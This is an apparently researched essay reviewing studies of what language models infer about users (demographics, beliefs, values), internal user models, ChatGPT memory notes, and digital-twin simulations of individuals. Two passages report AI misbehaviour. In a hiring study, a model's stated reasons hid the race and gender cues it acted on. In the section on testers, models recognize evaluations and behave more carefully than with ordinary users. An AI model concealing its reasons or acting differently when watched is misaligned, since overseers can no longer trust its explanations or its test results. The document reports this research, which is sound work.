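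Asking people whether a model described them accurately doesn't establish that it did. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then complete a questionnaire. The scores inferred from the conversations correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.38 to 0.58, and participants rated both as about equally accurate, at 4 out of 5. They did so even for extraversion and agreeableness, on which the two methods gave different average scores. People seem willing to accept a range of plausible descriptions of themselves.

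A better test would compare the model's and the questionnaire's scores with something independent of both, such as behavior. If a model and a nurse disagree about how anxious she is, we could see whose score better predicts how she copes with a bad week. Wright and colleagues took a step toward this, finding that models' scores predicted people's stress, social behavior and mental health diagnoses. But some participants may have mentioned these things in their recordings, and a model could repeat them without inferring anything about personality. It is still unknown whether models can predict the course of someone's relationships, health or career better than the person's own questionnaire can.

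## Comparisons of inferred facts and beliefs with what people report

The nurse from earlier examples might misjudge how anxious she is, but she knows her age, where she lives and how she voted. Researchers can therefore check guesses about facts more easily than guesses about personality, provided they ask the person.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later studies, but it didn't ask the writers about themselves. It collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and had nine models guess each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95.2% of the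 time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and least accurate for education (68%) and income (63%).

The researchers created the answer key themselves by reading each profile, with the forum names visible and a search engine for the hardest cases, and recording whatever they could work out. They scored the models only on the 1,066 labels they felt at least "quite certain" about. Eight facts about each of 520 people would make 4,160 labels, so the 85.5% score covers only about a quarter of the possible facts, the ones a careful human could also infer. If the researcher and the model both took a motorcycle enthusiast for a man, the model scored a point even if the writer was a woman. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could read a profile nearly as well as a human investigator, at about a hundredth of the cost, but it can't show how often either of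 them was right.

### Newer tests

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit profiles private, so later researchers have had to use other data, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a shortage of real-world datasets. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) applied the same direct method with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On synthetic profiles, the model inferred eight attributes with 88.7% accuracy. The researchers also tested it on 208 real Reddit users whose profile tags gave their age and sex, and who had written about 450 comments each on average. After the researchers removed comments that directly disclosed age or sex, the model inferred these two attributes with 92.1% accuracy. They counted an age range as correct if it contained the user's true age.

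Most of those comments contributed little. Khan and colleagues built a second system that traces each guess to the posts behind it, typically about 3% of a user's history. A model that saw only those posts was right 52% of the time. With the same number of randomly chosen posts, it was right 7.5% of the time, presumably because it usually declined to guess.

A model has little chance of correctly inferring facts about a person from a single short post. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had Claude guess nine facts about Twitter users from individual posts, which averaged 92 characters, and compared the guesses with the users' survey answers. Claude was right about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "woman". It was right about race 79% of the time, which always answering "White"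 would have matched. It correctly identified 96% of the White users, but only 17% of the Black users and 22% of the Hispanic users. On age, education, income and marital status, it also did no better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to guess for most posts.

### A thousand ChatGPT histories

Chatbot users write far more than one post, and often about their own lives. Zaman and Garimella collected ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers then removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or background, and had Llama 3.3, an open model, guess three facts about the users from the rest.

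| Fact | Always naming the most common category | Llama with the first 5% of the history | Llama with the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four brackets) | 40% | 43% | 52% |
| Gender | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Country | 43% | 59% | 81% |

Zaman and Garimella also trained a conventional classifier on word frequencies, topics and writing habits. They compared it with Llama using weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the categories, weighted by their size. Llama scored much higher on country (0.86 against 0.52), clearly higher on gender (0.76 against 0.64) and only slightly higher on age (0.51 against 0.48).

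For gender and country, they report that the model needed only the first 5% of the median user's history to settle on the right answer, which would be a few dozen messages for the average donor. But that median leaves out users for whom the model never settled on the right answer. The table, which includes them, shows that Llama's accuracy on country rose by 22 percentage points after the first 5%. Gender had mostly leaked by then. Age took much longer, with a median of 70% of the history even among the people Llama got right. More text sometimes lowered accuracy. For Brazilians, it fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it, for reasons that aren't clear.

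The country result probably depends heavily on obvious clues. Brazilians often write in Portuguese, and the filter targeted statements about the user, so it may have left in the names of local banks or cities. The privacy risk from leaked "anonymized" chats is much the same either way, but the 81% is weak evidence that models can infer country from subtle features of style.

### When the stereotype is wrong

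Llama's explanations for its guesses relied on four associations: technical topics with men, technical skill with the West, fluent English with the United States, and modern interests with youth. Models can invent explanations after the fact, but Llama's errors fit these associations. It guessed that nearly half of the women were men, but that only 8% of the men were women. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

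These associations also produce many of the right answers, just as guessing that a nurse is a woman is usually correct. Topic alone can be a strong clue. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that even simple classifiers often beat a naive guess at a Reddit user's gender or country, depending on what the user was discussing. The errors fall on people who don't fit the associations, such as women who ask about Linux.

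*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on people whose writing doesn't fit the stereotype. Three students had answered an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old wrote a formal, hedged paragraph about the concept, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to one of three labels giving the writer's age and gender, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

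| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The weaker models usually gave the 28-year-old woman the answer that was correct for the teenager. Reminding models that people adapt their writing to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest. Fable 5's success depended on having a list of options. When Lee asked for the teenager's age without one, Fable 5 gave an acceptable estimate only 26% of the time. These results show that a current model can avoid a stereotype that misleads others, at least when it can work by elimination. But all of the figures come from repeated runs on the same three texts, so they don't measure how common such errors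 are.

### Party, religion and values

Beliefs are harder to test, partly because it is often unclear whether a text has already stated them. Someone who writes only about football gives a reader much less to go on than someone who argues for a higher minimum wage. The second writer has stated a political opinion, and a reader who knows which opinions tend to go together can guess several more. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) studies the task of guessing opinions from other opinions on its own, using 64 statements that 376 American adults each rated.

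Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested both political and non-political writing. They had GPT-4o classify 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org as Republicans or Democrats, and checked its answers against the party each user had declared. The two groups were almost equal in size, so random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.75 on debates that users had filed under politics and 0.685 on all other debates. The second score means it was right about roughly 69 people in 100.

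Many of the other debates were on topics related to politics. Debates about religion scored 0.742, almost as high as politics, followed by science at 0.698 and health at 0.687. A health debate may well be about abortion. Scores were lower for sports, music, fashion and films, where people had stated fewer relevant opinions. Lee and colleagues repeated the test after removing texts that a classifier flagged as political, and accuracy stayed about the same. But an argument about whether God exists would probably pass that filter, even though the person making it expresses a belief that is related to party affiliation in the United States.

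GPT-4o did better on Reddit, scoring 0.799 from comments outside political forums. The researchers had no declared party to check against there, so they counted people as Republicans if members of a conservative forum had approved of their comments, and as Democrats if members of a Democratic forum had. These people are probably easier to recognize than ordinary voters. More text also helped, since the score was only 0.606 when GPT-4o used comments from one forum at a time.

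Both tests left out independents, who made up 29% of the people in Pagan and colleagues' survey. On those single posts, Claude guessed party no more accurately than if it had always answered "Democrat". It chose the correct ideology from five positions 35% of the time, compared with 31% if it had always answered "center".

Zaman and Garimella tested inferences about religion and voting on the histories of 212 of their Indian donors. Llama's weighted F1 was 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for which of three political camps a person had voted for. They don't report what always giving the most common answer would score on either. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the donors were similar, answering "Hindu" every time would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for Hindus. That gives an F1 of 0.89 for Hindus and 0 for everyone else, or a weighted F1 of 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.71. So Llama could have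 got its religion score without learning anything from the chats. YouTube searches gave a higher score, 0.83, but many of them were for particular prayers and rituals, which comes close to stating one's religion.

The most direct test of values is a small study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026). Twenty people chatted casually with a bot for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. A model then filled in a 57-item questionnaire for each person, covering 19 values such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature. Its scores matched the person's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure isn't impressive on a six-point scale, because always answering 4 would come within one point of anyone who answered 3, 4 or 5.

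A better test is agreement across people for each value separately. Yun and colleagues measured this with a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest of the 19 results were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement, but with only 20 people, chance probably inflated them.

Some of the errors came from the model assuming that people didn't care about topics they hadn't mentioned. One man rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave him a 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read its reasoning, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant cared a great deal about nature but also got a 2 for it. *Value Faces* (2026) reports the same problem from pilot tests, in which models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up in a conversation. The researchers added a "no data" option to prevent this. Models can sometimes infer a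 value correctly even when the person hasn't discussed it. The model correctly gave a third participant a 5 for national security, based on his strategy games and his reading about AI risk.

There is much less evidence on beliefs than on age, gender and country. The largest of these tests to use self-reports covers only political party, in one country, with a model from 2024. Moral judgments have been studied even less, although suitable data exist. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who also completed a questionnaire on moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity.

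### The nurse who opposes strikes

A model that guesses a person's beliefs well may only be inferring the person's group from the text and then guessing the beliefs common in that group. Models can clearly use group information this way. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model correctly identified the preferred party of 41.6% of people from the advertisements they had seen, well above the baselines. The advertisements contained nothing those people had written, but they could indicate group membership because advertisers choose their audiences partly by group.

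Suppose a study includes 100 nurses and 100 hospital managers, and 85 of the nurses and 30 of the managers support the right of hospital staff to strike. Our nurse is one of the 15 nurses who oppose it. One program predicts that everyone supports the right to strike. A second identifies each writer's job and predicts the majority view for that job. A third also detects some personal signs of disagreement with that majority, but it wrongly labels some writers as disagreeing.

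| Program | Right about all 200 people | Right about the 15 nurses who oppose strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the most common answer | 115 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Guesses from the job | 155 (77.5%) | 0 |
| Also reads personal signs | 162 (81%) | 9 |

The job-based program beats the usual baseline by 20 percentage points, though the only thing it uses about a nurse is her job. Only the third program could be right about our nurse, yet its overall score is just 3.5 points higher than the job-based program's. A study that reported only the third program's 81% and the baseline's 57.5% would make all of the improvement look like insight into individuals.

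Correctly inferring that the nurse opposes strikes also takes more evidence than one might expect. Suppose she makes a remark that opponents of strikes are three times as likely to make as supporters. Before the remark, the odds that she is an opponent are 15 to 85. Afterwards they are 45 to 85, a probability of 35%. A reader who weighed the remark correctly would still answer that she supports strikes. To change that answer, the remark would have to be more than about 5.7 times (85/15) as likely to come from an opponent as from a supporter.

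To show that a model can infer facts about individuals, a study therefore has to report how accurately one could guess those facts from people's actual jobs, ages and other group memberships alone. It should also report accuracy for people who disagree with most of their group, and how often the model wrongly labels others as dissenters, since a program that labeled everyone a dissenter would find all 15 nurses who oppose strikes. Probabilities would be more informative than yes-or-no answers. If a model gives the nurses who oppose strikes an average 30% chance of opposing them and the other nurses 12%, its estimates contain some information about individuals, even if it labels every nurse a supporter.

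Lee and colleagues compare GPT-4o with chance and with classifiers trained on text, but neither comparison shows how often a guess based on the writer's age, religion and region would have been right. In their analysis of individual words, GPT-4o was more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift, which suggests it relied on cultural stereotypes. But it was also confident about texts containing "abortion" and "minimum wage", which both parties used about equally often, so it must have drawn on what people said about those subjects. In such cases, though, the writer may have come close to stating the answer.

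## What models and chat products record about their users

In the tests so far, researchers asked a model to name or describe a writer. Chatbot users rarely ask for that. The nurse from earlier examples might only want help with an email about the rota. The model may still infer her sex, job or mood and adjust its answer to fit, and the company that runs the chatbot may save notes about her for later conversations.

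### Probing a model for its guesses

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers for each token. To build a probe for, say, the user's sex, researchers collect these numbers from many conversations with users whose sex they know, and fit a simple formula to them:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

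The *h*'s are the model's numbers. The researchers adjust the weights (the *w*'s) and the constant *b* until the score tends to be positive for women and negative for men, then test the formula on new conversations. If the formula predicts well there, the model's activity contains information about the user's sex.

A probe can detect information in a model's activity, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers use steering, which means changing the activity while the model writes an answer, for example by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations. If steering toward "woman" changes the model's advice, the information probably affects what the model writes.

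The best-known work of this kind, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, began in 2024 with Llama 2 Chat. Their probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. They also built a prototype dashboard that showed people these guesses and let them change the model's internal picture of them. Their 2025 paper, *What Kind of User Are You?*, reports evidence of the same four attributes in several open chatbots. In a later informal test on three small open models, steering toward higher socioeconomic status raised the models' recommended salaries by 141%.

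*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) concludes that the high accuracy of the 2024 probes neither establishes nor rules out an internal picture of the user. A classifier that only counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversations guessed the same attributes correctly 92% to 98% of the time, and none of the probes did clearly better. The conversations came from language models playing users with particular attributes, so the wording revealed those attributes. When a word-counting classifier is already right 95% of the time, a probe can do at most 5 points better, which leaves little room to show that the probed model has worked out anything more.

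Steering avoids this problem because it changes the model's activity while keeping the text the same. But pushing the activity toward "wealthy" might make a model write about expensive things even if it had inferred nothing about the user's income.

### Guesses in real conversations

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model believes about a user, whether or not the belief is true. Three small open models read about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts. For each one, they answered multiple-choice questions about the user on 13 subjects, including income, mood and intentions.

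The researchers then compressed a model's activity at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers and inserted them into a second copy of the model, which saw the questions but not the conversation. They adjusted the compression to make the second copy's answers as close as possible to the first copy's. The 128 numbers therefore had to contain the information needed to reproduce the model's answers about the user.

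Probes trained on artificial conversations worked poorly on natural ones. They reached an F1 score of at least 0.98 on chats that, like their training data, opened with an invented cue about the user, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses subtler cues. GPT-4o wrote sets of matching dialogues that differed only in hints such as foods and hobbies and never named the group those hints suggested.

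Steering with Holmov and colleagues' 128 numbers also changed ordinary answers, such as a film recommendation, so a model's impressions of a user can affect its answers even when nobody asks about the user. Still, a model might have everything it needs to estimate someone's income without doing so until a researcher asks. The steering method was imprecise in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed the intended belief 78% of the time but also changed the model's other beliefs about the user 37% of the time.

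When Holmov and colleagues averaged over all the conversations, the models' typical user was a middle-income European man with no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions. Only the good intentions came with high confidence. The researchers think this partly reflects who wrote the chats in their collection.

Steering Llama toward inferring that the user meant well also made it refuse the same harmful requests less often, though it still refused most of them. Steering its inference about the user's gender affected refusals no more than random changes of the same size. The models barely distinguished bad intentions from hostility or distrust of AI, so a rude user with a harmless question might face more refusals than a polite user asking the same question.

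A model can quickly revise its estimate of who it is talking to. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes probes for the user's age group in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When a different person took over the conversation, the model's estimate usually changed within about one turn, or immediately if the switch was announced in the text.

Outsiders can't run probes on commercial models such as Claude, but Anthropic can examine its own models. Its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, describes training one copy of Claude to put the model's internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions include traits of the user, such as gender. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the descriptions are better treated as leads to check than as a record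 of Claude's beliefs.

### Same question, different user

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for a model inferring a user's background from their prompts and adapting its answers. Researchers can test for it by asking the same question many times and changing only the cues about who is asking, which requires no access to the model's internal activity.

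The results depend heavily on which cue signals a user's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and direct statements such as "User is a Black male". In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), direct statements were the main source of differences between groups. Non-binary users received more liberal answers to political questions and more advice to see a doctor, and on some tasks the models were less accurate for them than for men. On some tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed when the researchers replaced a conversation history with a direct statement. A study that uses only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when people describe themselves, or find a bias that is absent when they do.

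A model can also form a strong impression of a user that barely affects its answers. In one informal test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chatted with two invented users. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other worked double shifts and struggled to heat an apartment. When both asked what salary to request, its suggestions were only about 2% apart, yet it later put the first user's income at $800,000 or more and the second's at about $85,000. Book recommendations did change with the style of the request. A cheerful message with an emoji got more romance, and a blunt one got more science fiction and thrillers. The emoji could have affected the choice directly, without any guess about gender.

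Hiring tests, in which the model infers the traits of a job applicant instead of the user, show that such effects can depend on details in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the groups got interviews at almost the same rate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, the rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favor of Black and female applicants. Deleting the description's language about diversity made little difference.

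The effect depended on details that an employer might not think to test. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black applicants by 6% to 9% when the models could answer only yes or no. The bias disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. In every case, its explanation gave other reasons and never mentioned race or gender.

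Removing names from the résumés didn't prevent the bias. Models also favored applicants who listed an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those who listed one at Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so the researchers tested whether race explained the preference. Using a different set of texts, they found directions in the activity of open models that separated people by race and gender, then set the activity along those directions to a neutral midpoint. That greatly reduced the college effect too, which suggests that the models were inferring race. Across all their tests on these models, it brought the differences below 2.5%.

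The largest recent experiment on user identity found small effects on average and large ones for a few people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. Claude Code already shows the model the account holder's email address, and the researchers added a name and background. The identities were divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented employees of the same organizations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

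Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would when the user was a well-known AI figure than when the user was a member of the public. It refused borderline requests from the two groups at similar rates. Its confidence hardly changed when the user was a celebrity from outside AI. But when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, it was 5 points less confident and showed suspicion of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often. It showed suspicion 14 points more often when the user was the linguist Emily Bender.

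Askell's effect on Claude's confidence was nearly eight standard deviations from the public's average, which is probably too far to be chance, even among 280 people. Zhong and colleagues also tested her name on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The people who stand out vary by model, though. In a test of all 280 users on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th.

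These results probably overstate how much a user's identity matters in general. Zhong and colleagues expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, and the ones they dropped mostly involved fairly objective questions. They also told the model who the user was. The blind authorship tests show that a model can sometimes infer this from the writing, but no one has tested whether it would then behave the same way.

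### What ChatGPT saves

ChatGPT's memory leaves a lasting record that users can read, unlike a model's internal activity. It consists of short notes that ChatGPT saves and can use in later conversations. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of their data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had requested and donated. The histories contained 2,050 notes about 65 of the users.

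Only 84 of the notes followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT apparently wrote the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search will miss some requests, but probably too few to change the overall result.

Dash and colleagues classified 52% of the notes as psychological. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a wish, goal or preference. Emotions appeared in 14% and beliefs in 11%. The category is broad enough to include both intimate notes, such as one that a user feared failure, especially in big career decisions, and notes recording only that someone was preparing for an interview or wanted to eat better.

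About 7% of all notes contained the kinds of information that European law protects most strictly, usually about health. About a third of the participants had something about their health in memory. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o sorted the notes and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time on personal data, so the 7% is approximate.

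Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is based on the share of a note's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, a weak test for someone with hundreds of conversations. The history also included earlier notes, so one mistaken note could make a later one look well supported. In a better test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

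Most notes therefore record what people told ChatGPT, but some are guesses. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." This guess is harmless and probably right. But a saved guess can affect conversations months later, whereas the small Llama model's estimate of a user's age changed within a turn.

Products that respond to a user's mood from moment to moment need more reliable guesses than these. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models repeatedly score call center conversations on 213 measures of the user's state. Only 31 met their standard for reliability. Many of the others gave stable averages but unstable scores for single conversations, so they might help a company study its calls but not decide how to treat the person on a given call. Even a reliable score can be wrong, as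 in the personality studies.

### Age and advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users to apply stricter settings to accounts that probably belong to minors. It uses signals such as account age and the times of day a person is active, so studies of writing alone can't show how accurate its predictions are. Those studies do suggest that age is hard to infer, as Zaman and Garimella found even with full ChatGPT histories.

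Even a good age classifier would restrict many adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the classifier catches 90% of them but flags 5% of adults. It will flag 90 minors and miss 10. It will also flag 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts will be adults.

Companies have also begun to use conversations for advertising. Meta started using people's chats with its AI assistant to choose ads in December 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, matched partly to the topic of the conversation. This doesn't require inferring anyone's personality, because a request for help planning a wedding, for example, is enough to choose relevant ads. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's notes are especially rich in goals and plans, which would be valuable to advertisers, but their data don't show whether anyone used the notes for advertising.

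### When the writer is a tester

A model being tested for dangerous behavior may infer from the text that it is talking to a tester. If it then behaves more carefully than it would with other users, the test will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own audits and reports that in some runs a model showed signs of recognizing the test. It chose its main case studies from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, but warns that this precaution is far from sufficient.

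Zhong and colleagues found more direct evidence that a tester's identity matters. When they told Claude that an invented user's job was to test it for misaligned behavior, it became less confident about what it would do and reasoned more often. For some of these users, it discussed being evaluated in 48% of its responses. When they gave it the names of real researchers instead, it rarely mentioned the user or a test, but its behavior still changed. Among the 24 models, most newer ones mentioned the user or a test less often than older ones did, but the changes in behavior persisted. A tester therefore can't assume that a model hasn't recognized a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

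## Tests of simulating a particular person

The nurse's hospital might ask its staff whether they would accept longer shifts in return for more days off. She has never written about this, so a model must estimate how she differs from other nurses on this question to predict her answer. Researchers test this ability by giving a model a large amount of information about a real person, having it answer new questions as that person would, and comparing its answers with the person's own. They call such a simulation a digital twin.

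### The case for digital twins

Park and colleagues barely beat guessing the most common answer when they predicted from demographic facts, but did much better when they gave the model an interview with each participant. An AI interviewer talked with each of the 1,052 participants for about two hours, following the script of an existing interview study, the American Voices Project, and adding its own follow-up questions. People told it their life stories and discussed social issues, and the average transcript has 6,491 words. The participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS) and a personality questionnaire and played several economic games for real money. They repeated all of these two weeks later.

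For the 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate each person using that person's interview, other survey answers, or both.

| Method | GSS answers predicted correctly | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
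| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each accuracy by participants' own consistency of 79.5%:

normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest consistency

The widely quoted 85% is a normalized accuracy from the paper's 2024 version, which used GPT-4o. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the twins got 85% of the answers right.

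The newer results make a stronger case than the 85% figure did. The best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. They also did as well as a conventional statistical model (72.6%), although that model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions and Claude had not seen those answers. The twins resembled the particular people they simulated, agreeing with the person's answers 73% of the time and with those of a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. Twins built from demographic facts agreed more often with that simulation than with the person. Three of the authors later co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

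The other main evidence comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions in early 2025. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability and finances, among other topics, and took an average of 2.4 hours to answer. The researchers held back 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgment and decision-making, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict each person's responses to them from their other answers. A fourth round of the survey repeated those tasks, which measured how consistent people's own answers were.

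Many of the answers were on numerical scales, so Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between prediction and answer) ÷ (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, while people repeating their own answers averaged 81.7%. The paper's headline figure of about 88% is the twins' average divided by the people's. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% after the same division, so the baseline for the headline figure is 72%.

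### A high score without telling people apart

Suppose two people answer a question with 90 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 70. A program that predicts 70 for both is wrong by 20 points each time, so its accuracy is 80%, though it uses no information about either person. If each person's answer moves by 10 points when they are asked again, their consistency is 90%, and the program's normalized accuracy is 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. A twin that predicted 60 and 20 would predict the difference between them exactly, but its accuracy before normalization would be only 70%.

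Ahn and colleagues checked whether this happens with real twins. For each item, they predicted that everyone would give the mean of other participants' answers, and they scored these predictions the same way as the twins' predictions. They used Twin-2K-500, a set of later studies with the same participants, an American election survey, and a collection of 210 social science experiments.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of simulations | Accuracy of item mean |
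|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Later studies, same participants | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Social science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4% | 73.3% |

The item mean performed best in every comparison. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins in the same reconstruction.

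*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Peng, Brucks and colleagues, including several creators of Twin-2K-500, tested the twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. Ahn and colleagues call this work the Megastudy. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the twins' accuracy was 74.8% with a person's full record, 74.6% with only 14 demographic facts, and 73.4% with no information about the person. Peng and colleagues also computed the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones for each outcome, which predicting the item mean can't raise. The average was only 0.197.

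The personality results of Park and colleagues are also easy to misread. Scores from twins built on demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with participants' Big Five scores, but this correlation was calculated across each person's five traits, so knowing which traits people tend to score high on is enough to raise it. The twins' average error was 0.65 points, the same as giving everyone the sample's average. In the earlier GPT-4o analysis, twins built from interviews had a correlation of 0.77 across each person's traits but 0.48 across people. Giving the newer twins both interviews and surveys reduced their average error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when participants retook the test.

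The item mean is a slightly unfair baseline for twins. It can be calculated only after other people have answered the question, while a twin can answer a question that nobody has been asked. A twin can also score worse than the item mean because its estimate of the average is wrong, even if it correctly predicts how the person differs from that average. Ahn and colleagues therefore also scored the twins on those differences alone.

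### The parts of an answer

Each answer is again the item mean plus a deviation, and they divide the deviation further:

deviation = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

In the earlier example, the nurse's support for hospital strikes is 85 and the average is 60. Of the 25-point difference, perhaps 5 points come from a tendency to give high answers to most questions (her person signal), 14 from lasting support for strikes in particular (her person-by-item signal), and 6 from noise, such as the effect of a bad shift the day before. A month later she might answer 77, with the same two signals and a noise of −2.

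Repeated answers to the same questions make it possible to separate the stable part of a person's answers from noise. The average of the stable part across all of a person's questions is the person signal, and the rest of the stable part is the person-by-item signal. On 49 questions from Twin-2K-500, the person signal made up 6.4% of the variance in deviations, the person-by-item signal 54.8%, and noise 38.8%. Most of what is stable about a person's answers is therefore specific to the question, and a general tendency to answer high or low accounts for little of it.

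The twins' predictions explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. The two stable parts of that variance add up to 61.2%, so the twins explained about 9% of the variance that any predictor could explain. They recovered about a third of the person signal, which is small, but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

People's own answers from the earlier round recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. Noise in those answers explains why they didn't recover all of it. Of the 38.8 points of noise, 37.5 are specific to single answers, so an earlier answer should recover about 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, close to the measured figure. The comparison with the twins is unequal because they never saw these earlier answers, but it shows that people were not answering at random and that the twins missed much of the predictable signal.

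In the Megastudy, the twins explained only 4.44% of the variance in deviations, but this was not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant with another participant's predictions, in 10,000 different shuffles, the share explained never rose above 0.04%.

### More information, newer models and more training

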